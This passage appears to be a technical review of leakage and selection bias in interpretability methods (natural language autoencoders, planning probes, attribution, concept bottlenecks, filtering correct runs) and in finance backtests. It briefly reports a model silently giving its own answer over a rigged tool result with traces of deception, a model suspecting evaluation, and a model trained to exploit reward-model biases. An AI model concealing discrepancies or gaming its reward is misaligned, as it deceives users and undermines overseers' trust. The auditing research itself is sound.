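Both start as copies of the model under study. A verbaliser that hasn't been trained on activations writes nonsense when given one in place of a word, so the team first trained it on summaries. They cut texts at random points, and Claude Opus 4.5 summarised each one up to the cut. At this stage the pair recovered 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and after full training they recovered 60% to 80%.

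Neither the summaries nor the verbaliser's input includes later text, so NLAs avoid the labelling leakage described above. But the instructions for the summaries were to describe the features a language model would use to predict what comes next, and the explanations contain many guesses about the text that follows. The verbaliser is also a complete language model, and it runs an activation from about two-thirds of the way up the original model through all its own layers. It could therefore compute something that the original model would compute only later, or never. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could infer things the activation doesn't encode.

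The Opus 4.6 verbaliser makes things up. Given a text about Korean history, it named a source that does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading the explanations for repeated themes.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims had no support in the text before the token or contradicted it. These figures probably make the explanations look worse than they are, because a correct account of what the model expected next would presumably count as unsupported. But when Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open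 models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas the original team had found a roughly constant rate.

Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a version of this. If the verbaliser consistently swapped "cat" and "dog" and the reconstructor swapped them back, reconstruction scores would stay the same, but human readers would be misled. The paper also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started an NLA with implausible claims. It reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal NLA but made only about a tenth as many plausible claims.

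### A wrong tool result and a reply in Russian

Used with care, NLA explanations can still show when something happened. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then gone back to that answer. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, but did not infer that it had planned to deceive.

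Combining the explanations from the whole transcript into one summary would have lost that distinction. The absence of earlier references isn't strong evidence against a plan, though, because verbalisers miss things. In another test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, and the explanations of neighbouring tokens didn't mention this suspicion. An attribution graph gave better support for the account of the sum. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed the tool's result when the model answered.

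In a second case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One user mentioned vodka and got a reply in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka", which suggested that the model had formed an idea of the user's native language early on. The team then counted the explanations' references to languages across five transcripts that ended in a switch and plotted them by position. References to the eventual language appeared well before the reply, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

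The plotted lines are Gaussian-weighted averages over a window of 5% of the transcript. The caption doesn't state whether the window is centred on each token. If it is, every point on the line includes later explanations, and the line can start to rise before the references do. In a 1,000-token transcript, a centred window covers 50 tokens, so if the references start abruptly at token 400, the line starts to rise at about token 375. If the Gaussian's standard deviation is a quarter of the window, the line reaches a tenth of its final height about 15 tokens early and half of it at token 400. In a 4,000-token transcript, the line could start to rise up to 100 tokens early. If the window covers only earlier tokens, the references would seem to start late instead.

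Smoothing causes the same fault here as in a two-sided economic trend, but it affects only the plot. Each explanation comes from a single activation, so anyone can check whether the unsmoothed explanations mention "Russian" before the word "vodka" appears. The team also replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They later found faulty training data with prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language. Neither finding depends on the plot. The champagne test shows only that the model didn't need the word "vodka", but together with the training data it makes an early guess about the user's language quite believable.

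### The planned rabbit

An explanation that names a future word can lead readers to a stronger conclusion, that the model has planned the word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times. The verbaliser hadn't been given the second line, but it may have inferred "rabbit" from the carrot and the need to rhyme with "grab it", as most people could.

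To test this, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$ between the results and added it to the activation at the line break:

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and usually rhymed with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect in Opus 4.6, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku it consistently produced "mouse", at a layer where earlier work had located the plan.

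So something at the line break can control the rhyme. But the edit contained the word "mouse" and, as the team points out, might have made that word more likely anywhere. A different experiment is more convincing because the edit named no number for the model to repeat. The team asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Steering with a random direction had less effect.

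### Predicting the future from the text alone

Many claims about planning rely on probes that predict a model's later words from its current activations. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) trains probes on a prompt's activations to predict features of the coming answer, such as its length, and counts any non-trivial success as planning. But *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out that a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 needs no plan, even though its later text is very predictable.

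A probe that predicts a later word from a model's activations should be compared with a reader who predicts the same word from the text so far, because the activations contain no more information about the future than that text does. If the reader does as well as the probe, the probe's success is not evidence for or against a plan, since a model that plans can also be predictable. The comparison also depends on how good the reader is, because an ideal reader could rerun the model and match any probe.

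Researchers have mostly used weaker baselines. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared probes with random guessing on an artificial language of 32 tokens, and the probes were clearly better only for the next token. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used only how common each token is as a baseline. Their probes did no better than this baseline at eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, but did much better at a similar distance in couplets. However, a reader who saw a couplet's first line would also know which sound to expect.

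*Before the Choice* (2026) uses a stricter design for planning tasks. Each problem has a twin in which two possible next states swap roles, so that the one leading to the reward becomes a dead end. The labels and the chosen action stay the same, and a probe that learned only a fixed preference must fail on one of the two problems. The study decoded a good deal about the problems' layout but found no evidence that this information came from the model's handling of the particular question. One control recovered some targets perfectly without using the model's state at the decision.

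### What counts as a plan

Recent studies require more evidence of planning than a successful probe. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *forward planning*, in which an early activation represents a later goal word, from *backward planning*, in which that representation shapes the words leading up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* requires causal evidence of both. For example, after "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin and later write it. This is backward planning only if the representation of Austin also causes the model to write "is", which it could easily have written anyway.

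Probes can fail even the first requirement. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes a test in which models continued a story with a sentence that introduced an animal. Probes at the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well in some models, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 for Llama-3 8B. The researchers then replaced that token's activations, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The new animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the models usually still wrote the original one. The models may also have kept the information at other positions, but the probes' success didn't show that they used it at this one.

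Couplets show the same gap between what can be decoded and what affects the output. Ma and Rui could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested. They then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break changed the rhyme in up to 63% of samples, at layer 33, and five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer, but patching the last word of the first line was effective. Those two models seem to retrieve the rhyme from that word when they generate the rhyming word. The patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between models is large.

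Maar and colleagues attribute planning more broadly, to all 23 models they tested, including some with only a billion parameters. They changed a model's rhyme by adding to its activations the average difference between activations on lines with two different rhymes, often at the last word of the first line. But this would also work on a model that hadn't planned anything and only looked back at that word when choosing its rhyme.

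Their evidence for backward planning is better. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the models fill in the ending. The models produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the second line must already have been leading towards it. This is a legitimate use of later text, because it tests an effect. Still, a shared subject could explain some of the result. A first line about carrots makes rabbits likely in the second, whether or not the model is planning the rhyme.

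*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* finds little backward planning in couplets by Qwen-3 models. Steering the rhyme latents of the larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The evidence was stronger for planning one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Qwen-3 14B chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. Switching off its latents for the coming noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening these latents helped when models had wrongly preferred "a".

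In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) search for plans automatically. A latent qualifies if its direction promotes a later word of the output and if suppressing the latent early changes the next word and the words in between, and removes the later word. By this standard, Gemma 2 2B improvised its ending to the carrot couplet, "a crunchy habit", but planned in some programming tasks. The researchers put ambiguous cases, such as words that also occur in the prompt, in a "can't say" category.

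In one of their examples, the model wrote a formula for tetrahedral numbers that contains $(n+2)$, and they trace the plan for the "2" back to layer 0 at the word "find", near the start of the prompt. If "find" comes before "tetrahedral" in the task, as seems likely, the activation there can't depend on which numbers the task asks for. Suppressing the latent did change the program, but the latent could hardly have been a plan for this formula. It looks like one only because the researchers knew that a "2" would come later.

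### Whether verbalisers add anything to the text

The same baseline applies to verbalisers, which are tools that describe activations in words. Li and colleagues asked two kinds of verbaliser for simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text, and put the same questions to an ordinary model that saw only the text. With Llama 3.1 8B, the text-only model and the better verbaliser were each right 64% of the time, and the other verbaliser 38%. A test like this can't show that a verbaliser reports anything from inside the model. When the studied model had learned invented facts that the verbalisers hadn't, the verbalisers named none of those facts correctly.

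*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test based on surprising behaviour found in real conversations. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misread a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed its parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Another AI model had to predict whether such changes to a prompt would alter the behaviour. That model did no better with NLAs, sparse autoencoders or a verbaliser that answers questions than with the transcript alone. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but of the cases where the feature caused the behaviour, they stated this in only 0.6%.

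Denamganaï found that NLA texts identify a conversation well but barely help a reader tell a true account of it from a close false one. With the NLA's text, an AI judge scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, on a scale where 0% means the evidence was uninformative and 100% means a perfect ranking. With the transcript, it scored at least 92%. Since a transcript can't settle every question, he also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe found this information in the activation, but the NLA texts never mentioned the hint.

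There is evidence on the other side. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B when a piece of prose was written, what an essayist's native language was and how old a blogger was. For nearly all of 32 phrasings of the questions, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of a few activations than when it read the document itself. The information was already in the document, since the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 could extract much more of it from the text alone. The NLA put the information in a form that Qwen3-8B could use. That helps an auditor, although the verbaliser may have made some of the inferences itself.

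NLAs also helped AI agents investigate a model that Anthropic had secretly trained to exploit known biases in its reward system, even when the agents had no access to its training data. The transcripts alone revealed this motive less reliably. But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise, the verbaliser started as a copy of the same model and inherited its knowledge of those biases. This makes the NLA useful for finding out what the model had learned, but weaker evidence of what a particular activation contained.

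Efforts to make NLAs more useful can also make them worse at showing when a computation happened. Bazzani and Mossing built a version whose verbaliser reads layers 8 to 35 at a token, although its reconstructor still has to recover only layer 24. It was better at finding concepts that they had injected at layer 12. A further version also reads layer 24 activations from earlier tokens. These extra inputs are sensible for an audit of the whole run, but they cause reading-time leakage when the text is used as a description of layer 24, because it could include a concept that first forms in layer 30.

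## Explanations built or selected with the answer known

Explaining why a network answered "cat" usually requires giving the explanation tool the answer "cat", and the explanation can then reveal that answer in ways the input didn't. This is easiest to see in feature attribution, where a method scores each part of the input for importance and people look at the few highest-scoring parts.

### Choosing inputs to suit the label

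Attribution methods such as SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM compute scores $e(x, y)$ from both the input $x$ and a class $y$. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove in *Don't be fooled* that if $y$ is the true label, the top-scoring features can predict the label better than the whole input does.

The proof is an example with two features. The first, $x_1$, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the second, $x_2$, is always 1/2, and the label is 1 with probability $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. The method reveals only $x_1$ when its value makes the actual label more likely, and only the uninformative $x_2$ when it doesn't.

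Suppose $x_1$ is 0.2, so label 1 has a probability of 0.35. If the label is 0, the reader sees $x_1$ and correctly gives label 0 a probability of 0.65. If the label is 1, the reader sees only $x_2$ and gives label 1 a probability of 0.5, which is too high. The probability the reader gives the actual label is never too low and is sometimes too high. Over all inputs, the average log-likelihood of the label is −0.55 when the reader sees only the revealed feature and −0.65 when the reader sees both features.

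A reader who knows how the method chooses which feature to reveal can do better still. If the method reveals an $x_1$ below 1/2, the label must be 0, because otherwise the method would have hidden that value. This reader guesses the label correctly 81% of the time from one feature, while the best guess from both features is correct 62.5% of the time.

Scores $e(x)$ that depend only on the input can't beat the whole input in this way. Write $x_e$ for the features they select. The label can influence the selection only through the input, so the three form a chain,

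$$y \to x \to x_e, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad I(y; x_e) \le I(y; x).$$

The data-processing inequality applies again here, with selection as the processing step. Someone who interprets the selected features imperfectly will only do worse. Using the true label breaks the Markov chain that the inequality assumes, because the label then affects the explanation directly.

In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, a model might estimate a 55% chance that a patient will return to hospital, based on a discharge summary that includes the phrase "denies chest pain". If the patient did return, an explanation method given that outcome may leave out "denies", and the remaining words may suggest an 80% chance.

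Many people give the explanation method the model's predicted label instead of the true one. Since the prediction is computed from the input, the chain holds and the explanation can't leak the true label on average. But it can make the prediction look too certain for a particular patient by leaving out evidence against it. Like a later token, the true label adds information that the network never had, whereas the predicted label, like a later layer, adds only the network's later computation.

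As an alternative, Jethani and colleagues propose SHAP-KL, which values a set of features $s$ by how well it preserves the probabilities of all the classes:

$$v_x(s) = -\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x_s)\big).$$

They tested ten methods on electrocardiograms, retinal photographs and discharge summaries. When given the true label, many of the seven class-dependent methods selected features that predicted the label better than the full input did on all three datasets. Some of this improvement could be error in the model that scored the selections. SHAP-KL and a faster version roughly indicate the size of that error, because the theorem rules out leakage for them. Each scored slightly higher than the full input on one dataset, but by a smaller margin than the class-dependent methods, so leakage probably explains most of the improvement those methods showed.

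With the predicted label, the results were closer. Methods that consider all classes did better on average on two of the datasets, but LIME and a variant of SHAP were best on the discharge summaries. Class-dependent methods remain suitable when the class is the same for every input, for example to find which parts of molecules make them more likely to stop bacteria growing.

### Selections that encode the answer

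Even an explanation that never uses the true label can be misleading. By the theorem, the selected features can't predict the label better than the whole input, but the choice of features can still reveal more than their values do. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) cites a system for recognising handwritten digits that selected a single pixel per image and kept its full accuracy. Its selector had identified the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position.

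Their own example has two independent bits and asks for their sum:

| Bits | What the method reveals | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | The first bit is 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | The second bit is 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | The second bit is 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Each line reveals something different, so the reader can always work out the sum from an average of 0.75 bits. Read literally, "the first bit is 1" should leave the reader unsure whether the sum is 1 or 2.

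Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a method avoids this problem exactly when its choice depends only on what it reveals. Let $h$ be the choice, and $x_{\text{in}}$ and $x_{\text{ex}}$ the revealed and hidden values. Then the condition is

$$p(h \mid x_{\text{in}}) = p(h \mid x_{\text{in}}, x_{\text{ex}}, y).$$

Their method, *sequential unmasking without reversion*, satisfies it by revealing features in steps. The first step is the same for every input. Each later choice, including whether to stop, depends only on the values already revealed, and the method can't withdraw a revealed feature. This is the same restriction as in filtering. The drawback is that, in the example, the method would have to reveal both bits to determine the sum.

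Lists of a network's latents can fail the same test. Someone who predicts the answer from the ten latents that Shu, Wu and colleagues selected for that answer may be using the choice of latents as well as their activations.

### Concepts that contain the label

*Concept bottleneck models* have an explanation built into the network. They first predict concepts that people have named, such as "black wings", and then predict a label, such as a bird's species, from the concept values. In principle, anyone can see the reasons for a prediction and correct a concept that the model got wrong.

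Let $g$ be the part that predicts the concepts $c$ from the input and $f$ the part that predicts the label from them. Developers often train both together by minimising

$$\lambda\, \mathcal{L}_c\big(g(x), c\big) + \mathcal{L}_y\big(f(g(x)), y\big).$$

The second term rewards $g$ for putting any information that helps predict the label into the concept values. This resembles fitting-time leakage in a lens, except that the training changes the network itself, so the network actually has information about the answer at the concept stage. The mistake is assuming that a value called "black wings" is only about wings.

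Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) show this in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* with two concepts and a label that is true if either concept is true ($c_1$ OR $c_2$). When they trained the two parts separately and rounded the concept values to 0 or 1, nothing could leak. With joint training and $\lambda = 1$, the values for the first concept also varied with the second concept and the label. With $\lambda = 0.01$, these values were distributed more like the label than like the first concept.

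Ordinary accuracy scores can miss this. Suppose a model gives the first concept a value of 0.05 when neither concept is true, 0.4 when only the second is, and 0.95 when the first is. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model identifies the first concept perfectly. But the value also reveals the label, which is true whenever the value is above 0.05.

To measure such leakage, Parisini and colleagues compare how much the predicted value $\hat c_i$ and the true concept $c_i$ say about the label:

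$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $H(y)$ is the total information in the label. If each concept is true half the time, independently of the other, the true first concept carries 38% of that information. The value in the example carries all of it, so its score is 0.62. A similar measure detects concept values that contain too much about each other.

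They also tested what happens when people replace all the predicted concepts with the true ones, which ought to help. In one comparison, two models trained on images of 3D shapes both identified every concept and label correctly. Given the true concepts, one lost no accuracy, while the other, trained with a lower $\lambda$, lost 67 percentage points. The second model had relied on extra information in its predicted concept values that the true values don't contain. Across eight datasets, the label-leakage score's correlation with this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an earlier measure.

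In 14 of 15 comparisons, leakage was worse when the concepts were not enough to determine the label. Parisini and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from features of a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so training may lead the model to encode clues about spread in its value for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

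### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) responds that real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. On a bird-recognition task with only 22 concepts, a model trained to avoid leakage was right 48% of the time, compared with 73% for a hybrid model with 500 additional, unnamed activations.

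Hybrid models trained in the usual way barely respond when people correct their concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga fixed this by adding a second label loss, calculated after setting every concept to its true value. The hybrid then identified concepts about as well as the leak-free model and was more accurate over a series of corrections. The two models also used the concepts similarly. Of the five activations with the most weight for each species, they shared an average of 4.3, compared with 4.5 for two leak-free models with different random starts.

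Espinosa Zarlenga therefore asks how the hybrid is less interpretable, since the usual measures don't show it and critics rarely define the term. This is a fair challenge. One possible answer is that people can work out the leak-free model's prediction, right or wrong, from its concept values alone, but can't do this with the hybrid, whose extra accuracy must come largely from unnamed activations. However, the hybrid can keep the additional information in those separate activations, so its value for "black wings" may be more trustworthy than the values in the OR example. Whether leakage does harm depends on whether someone wants to explain the prediction completely or just read one concept accurately. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage can stop a model from responding to corrections, and that worries about models learning shortcuts are legitimate.

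### Keeping only the correct runs

Before analyzing a model, circuit researchers often keep only the prompts that it answers correctly. This filter changes what the results mean, but there is a good reason to use it, since a model that can't do a task may have no mechanism for it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, that a model should generally perform a task well for the analysis to be meaningful.

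Suppose a mechanism is active in 60% of runs and gives the right answer in 95% of them. In the other runs the model guesses, and is right half the time. For every 100 runs:

| | Runs | Mechanism active | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 77 | 57 | 74% |
| Wrong | 23 | 3 | 13% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60% |

Someone who looks only at the correct runs will think that the model uses the mechanism in 74% of cases. In general, if $M$ means that the mechanism is active and $C$ that the answer is correct,

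$$\frac{P(M \mid C)}{P(\text{not } M \mid C)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(C \mid M)}{P(C \mid \text{not } M)}.$$

Here the odds rise from 1.5 to 2.85. The distortion grows as correct guesses become less likely. If guesses were right only 5% of the time, the mechanism would account for 97% of correct runs. Investors make a similar mistake when they judge a strategy only by the funds that survived.

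The filter also doesn't guarantee that the remaining runs work the same way. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) re-examined the 1,209 correct completions behind a well-known study of factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They judged that 510 probably relied on shortcuts, such as guessing where people were born from their names, and that 365 involved facts too obscure for the model to have memorised.

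They then built separate sets of recalled facts, shortcuts and guesses, and used patching to find which activations mattered. Only the recalled facts clearly showed the peak that the earlier study had reported in the middle MLP blocks at the last token of the subject. A mixture of all three sets also showed the peak, although only a third of it was recalled facts. The average over the mixture would therefore support a conclusion that was wrong for 67% of the sample. Saynova and colleagues don't claim this proves the original study's result came from such a mixture.

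### False relationships between mechanisms

Filtering on the answer can also make independent mechanisms look related. Suppose mechanisms A and B are each active in half of all runs, independently, and the answer is correct exactly when at least one is active. The correct runs are then split equally among A alone, B alone, and both. In these runs, A is active every time B is inactive, but only half the time when B is active.

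The filter creates this pattern by removing the runs in which both mechanisms were inactive. Neither mechanism affects the other, although the pattern looks like self-repair, with A switching on to compensate for a missing B. Statisticians call a shared effect of two causes a *collider*. Here the collider is the correct answer, and the false relationship that comes from selecting on it is called *collider bias*.

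A related error, *post-treatment bias*, comes from selecting on something that the experiment has changed. Suppose the model's scores favour the right answer by margins of 1, 2, 4 and 5 in four runs, and removing a component lowers each margin by 3. The new margins are −2, −1, 1 and 2, so the model gets two answers wrong. If we average only the correct answers, the margin falls by 1.5, from 3 to 1.5, which is half the real effect, because the second average leaves out the two runs that became wrong.

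Researchers can avoid this by choosing runs based on the unedited model's answers and keeping every chosen run, whatever happens after the edit. The edit can't have influenced that choice. The result still applies only to prompts that the model originally answered correctly.

### What happens in the wrong runs

Studies that also examine wrong answers suggest that filtering for correct answers can mislead in two ways. Sometimes the mechanism is weaker in wrong runs, so the correct runs exaggerate how often the model uses it. Sometimes the mechanism is still present in wrong runs but something else outweighs it, so the correct runs make it look more decisive than it is.

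de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, found some of each. They located the units that 13 models use for sums written in digits, such as 44 + 22, and measured how strongly the same units contributed when the sums were in words. Median accuracy was 87% for digits, but 36% for English words and 7% for Italian ones. When the units contributed little, the models almost always got the sum wrong. When they contributed a lot, the models were right more often but still made many mistakes. Looking only at the correct sums would have hidden those mistakes.

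Attribution patching usually measures effects on the score of the right answer. When a model is mostly wrong, this finds the circuit that would produce the right answer, which may not be the one the model uses. To avoid this use of the right answer, de Varda and colleagues measured how much higher the model scored its own answer to a sum than the answer it gave when plus and minus were swapped.

Mueller and colleagues address the same problem with two scores for a circuit-finding method. Let $f$ be the model's preference for the right answer when only the circuit is working normally, on a scale where the full model scores 1 and a model with every component replaced scores 0. One score averages $f$ over circuits of different sizes. The other averages $|1 - f|$, which measures how far the circuit's behavior is from the full model's. If a circuit leaves out a component that pushes the model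 towards mistakes, $f$ might rise to 1.2, which improves the first score but worsens the second.

Two studies compare attribution graphs for correct and incorrect answers. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3 8B answer questions using retrieved documents, and collected 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three datasets. The graphs for correct answers had longer paths and relied more on the middle layers, while those for incorrect answers relied more on early layers. The questions the model got wrong may be harder or worded differently, so the comparison doesn't show that short paths cause errors.

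Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained a classifier to detect wrong reasoning steps from the shape of the graphs. Given one wrong and one correct arithmetic step, it rates the wrong one as more likely to be wrong 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best alternative. On school maths problems, the figures were 70% and 63%. The signs of error differed between kinds of task, but in some cases Zhao and colleagues corrected a faulty step by editing a single latent, which is better evidence of a cause than the classifier's accuracy.

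Other studies find the right answer inside a model even when its output is wrong. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven models choose the number of closing brackets in a line of code. In CodeLlama-7b, one attention head favoured the right number almost every time, while the whole model was right 96% of the time. The researchers conclude that errors occur when many unreliable components outweigh the few reliable ones. In support of this, they raised some models' accuracy from 0% to about 100% by strengthening the reliable components. They had chosen those components using known answers, but kept separate prompts for testing.

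*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on the final layer could identify the right answer in 74% of the runs where the model gave a wrong one, compared with 2% by chance. The paper does not present its estimate of the information involved as a strict bound, because selecting only errors may change how varied the right answers are. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) tracked short factual answers through four models and found that wrong answers form in the same way as right ones. At the layer where the answer first appears, a near miss looks like a right answer that came second. A circuit found by studying only correct runs could therefore be the general mechanism for producing an answer and not explain why the answer was right.

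### When the filter is legitimate

Filtering is fine if the claim is only about correct runs. In the worked example, the model did use the mechanism in 74% of the runs it answered correctly. It would be a mistake to apply that figure to all runs, or to conclude that the mechanism is why the model succeeds. The causal claim requires a comparison with the wrong runs, or an experiment that switches the mechanism off in runs chosen without regard to the answer.

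Researchers who filter runs should report the model's accuracy, the number of runs they removed, and the same measurement on the removed runs. Readers can then calculate the overall figure, which here is 57 plus 3 out of 100. Using equal numbers of correct and wrong runs, as Guo and colleagues do, helps in comparing the two groups, but the average is misleading unless each group is weighted by how common it is. In the example, the unweighted average would put the mechanism's share at 44% instead of 60%.

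## Look-ahead bias in finance: how it arises, how it is measured and how it is prevented

Judging an investment strategy only by the funds still open today is the same mistake as studying only a network's correct runs. Finance researchers have studied such errors for decades, mostly in *backtests*, which simulate how an investment rule would have performed in the past. A backtest goes through historical data date by date, works out what the rule would have bought or sold, and adds up the profits and losses. The test is fair only if each decision uses only what an investor could have known on that date, and using later information is called *look-ahead bias*.

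### Accounts that nobody had seen yet

Suppose a company's financial year ends on 31 December and it publishes its accounts in March. If a database files the accounts under December, a simulated strategy in a backtest can buy the shares in January based on profits that outsiders didn't yet know about. Corrections cause a similar problem. If the company reports a profit of $10 million and then reduces it to $2 million, and the database keeps only the second figure, the strategy can avoid the shares before the correction is announced. Some databases have also added companies once they became successful and filled in their earlier years, so a backtest covering those years selects from companies that later succeeded.

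Banz and Breen (1986), in *Sample-Dependent Results Using Accounting and Market Data*, chose portfolios using the standard version of Compustat, a widely used database of company accounts, and again using a database free of both late information and after-the-fact selection. The two sets of portfolios earned significantly different returns. They also tested a hypothesis about accounting data and share prices, and reached different conclusions depending on the database.

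In a more dramatic case, an earlier study sorted shares by how far their earnings differed from expectations and found abnormal returns (returns beyond what a standard model predicts) of about 40%. Reinganum (1981) found none. He collected the actual announcement dates instead of assuming them, but he also took earnings from the *Wall Street Journal* instead of Compustat and used data from outside the original study's period, so we can't tell how much of the 40% came from wrong dates.

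The most direct remedy is a *point-in-time database*, which stores each figure with the date it became public and keeps the old version when a company corrects it. Researchers without one can instead treat accounts as unavailable until some time after the financial year ends. Linnainmaa and Roberts (2017), in *The History of the Cross Section of Stock Returns*, studied 36 patterns in share returns that other researchers had found using accounting data. According to a summary by the investment research site CXO Advisory, they treated accounts as available six months after the end of the financial year. A delay prevents the use of unpublished accounts, but it doesn't recover the original figures if a company later corrected them.

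### Funds that closed

Take 100 funds, of which half gain 20% in a year and half lose 20%. The average return is zero. If half of the losing funds then close and disappear from the database, the average of the remaining 75 is

$$\frac{50 \times 20\% + 25 \times (-20\%)}{75} = +6.7\%.$$

This is *survivorship bias*. Baquero, ter Horst and Verbeek (2002), in *Survival, Look-Ahead Bias and the Persistence in Hedge Fund Performance*, found it in a database of 1,797 hedge funds. From 1994 to early 2000, funds still in the database at the end averaged returns of 3.8% a quarter, while those that had left averaged 1.2%. The survivors' average return was about 2.1 percentage points a year higher than the average for all funds.

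In *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002) found that the bias in US mutual funds grew with the length of the sample, from 0.07% a year in one-year samples to 1% a year in samples longer than 15 years.

Adding the closed funds back into the database corrects the simple average, but closures can still bias tests of whether good performance lasts. These tests often rank funds on one period's returns and then measure their returns in the next. A fund that closes in between has no second return, so it drops out of the comparison even if the database includes it. In research on funds, "look-ahead bias" often refers only to the bias this causes.

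Such a comparison can produce what looks like lasting skill when no manager has any. Suppose that each year calm funds gain or lose 5% and risky funds gain or lose 20%, always with even odds, and that a fund closes after losing more than 10% in a year. The only risky funds left after two years are those that gained 20% twice. Among the surviving funds, the best performers of the first year therefore all did well again in the second, while the calm funds averaged zero.

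Suppose instead that a fund closes if it loses more than 10% over the two years together. A risky fund that lost 20% in the first year survives only if it gains 20% in the second. The risky funds that gained in the first year all survive, and they average zero in the second. In the same set of funds, bad performance now seems to lead to good performance.

Leaving out failed funds can strengthen or weaken the evidence that performance lasts, so it doesn't always make a strategy look better. Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, showed that differences in volatility make the returns of surviving funds look predictable. In some of their numerical examples, this effect was strong enough to explain the evidence for lasting performance. But Carhart and colleagues found that looking only at survivors weakened that evidence, probably because US mutual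 funds tend to close after several bad years instead of one.

ter Horst, Nijman and Verbeek (2001), in *Eliminating Look-Ahead Bias in Evaluating Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, correct the bias with weights. They estimate each fund's chance of surviving from its past returns, its age and the state of the economy, and give more weight to survivors of a kind that often closes. In the example with 100 funds, half of the losers survived, so each surviving loser should count twice:

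$$\frac{50 \times 20\% + 2 \times 25 \times (-20\%)}{100} = 0.$$

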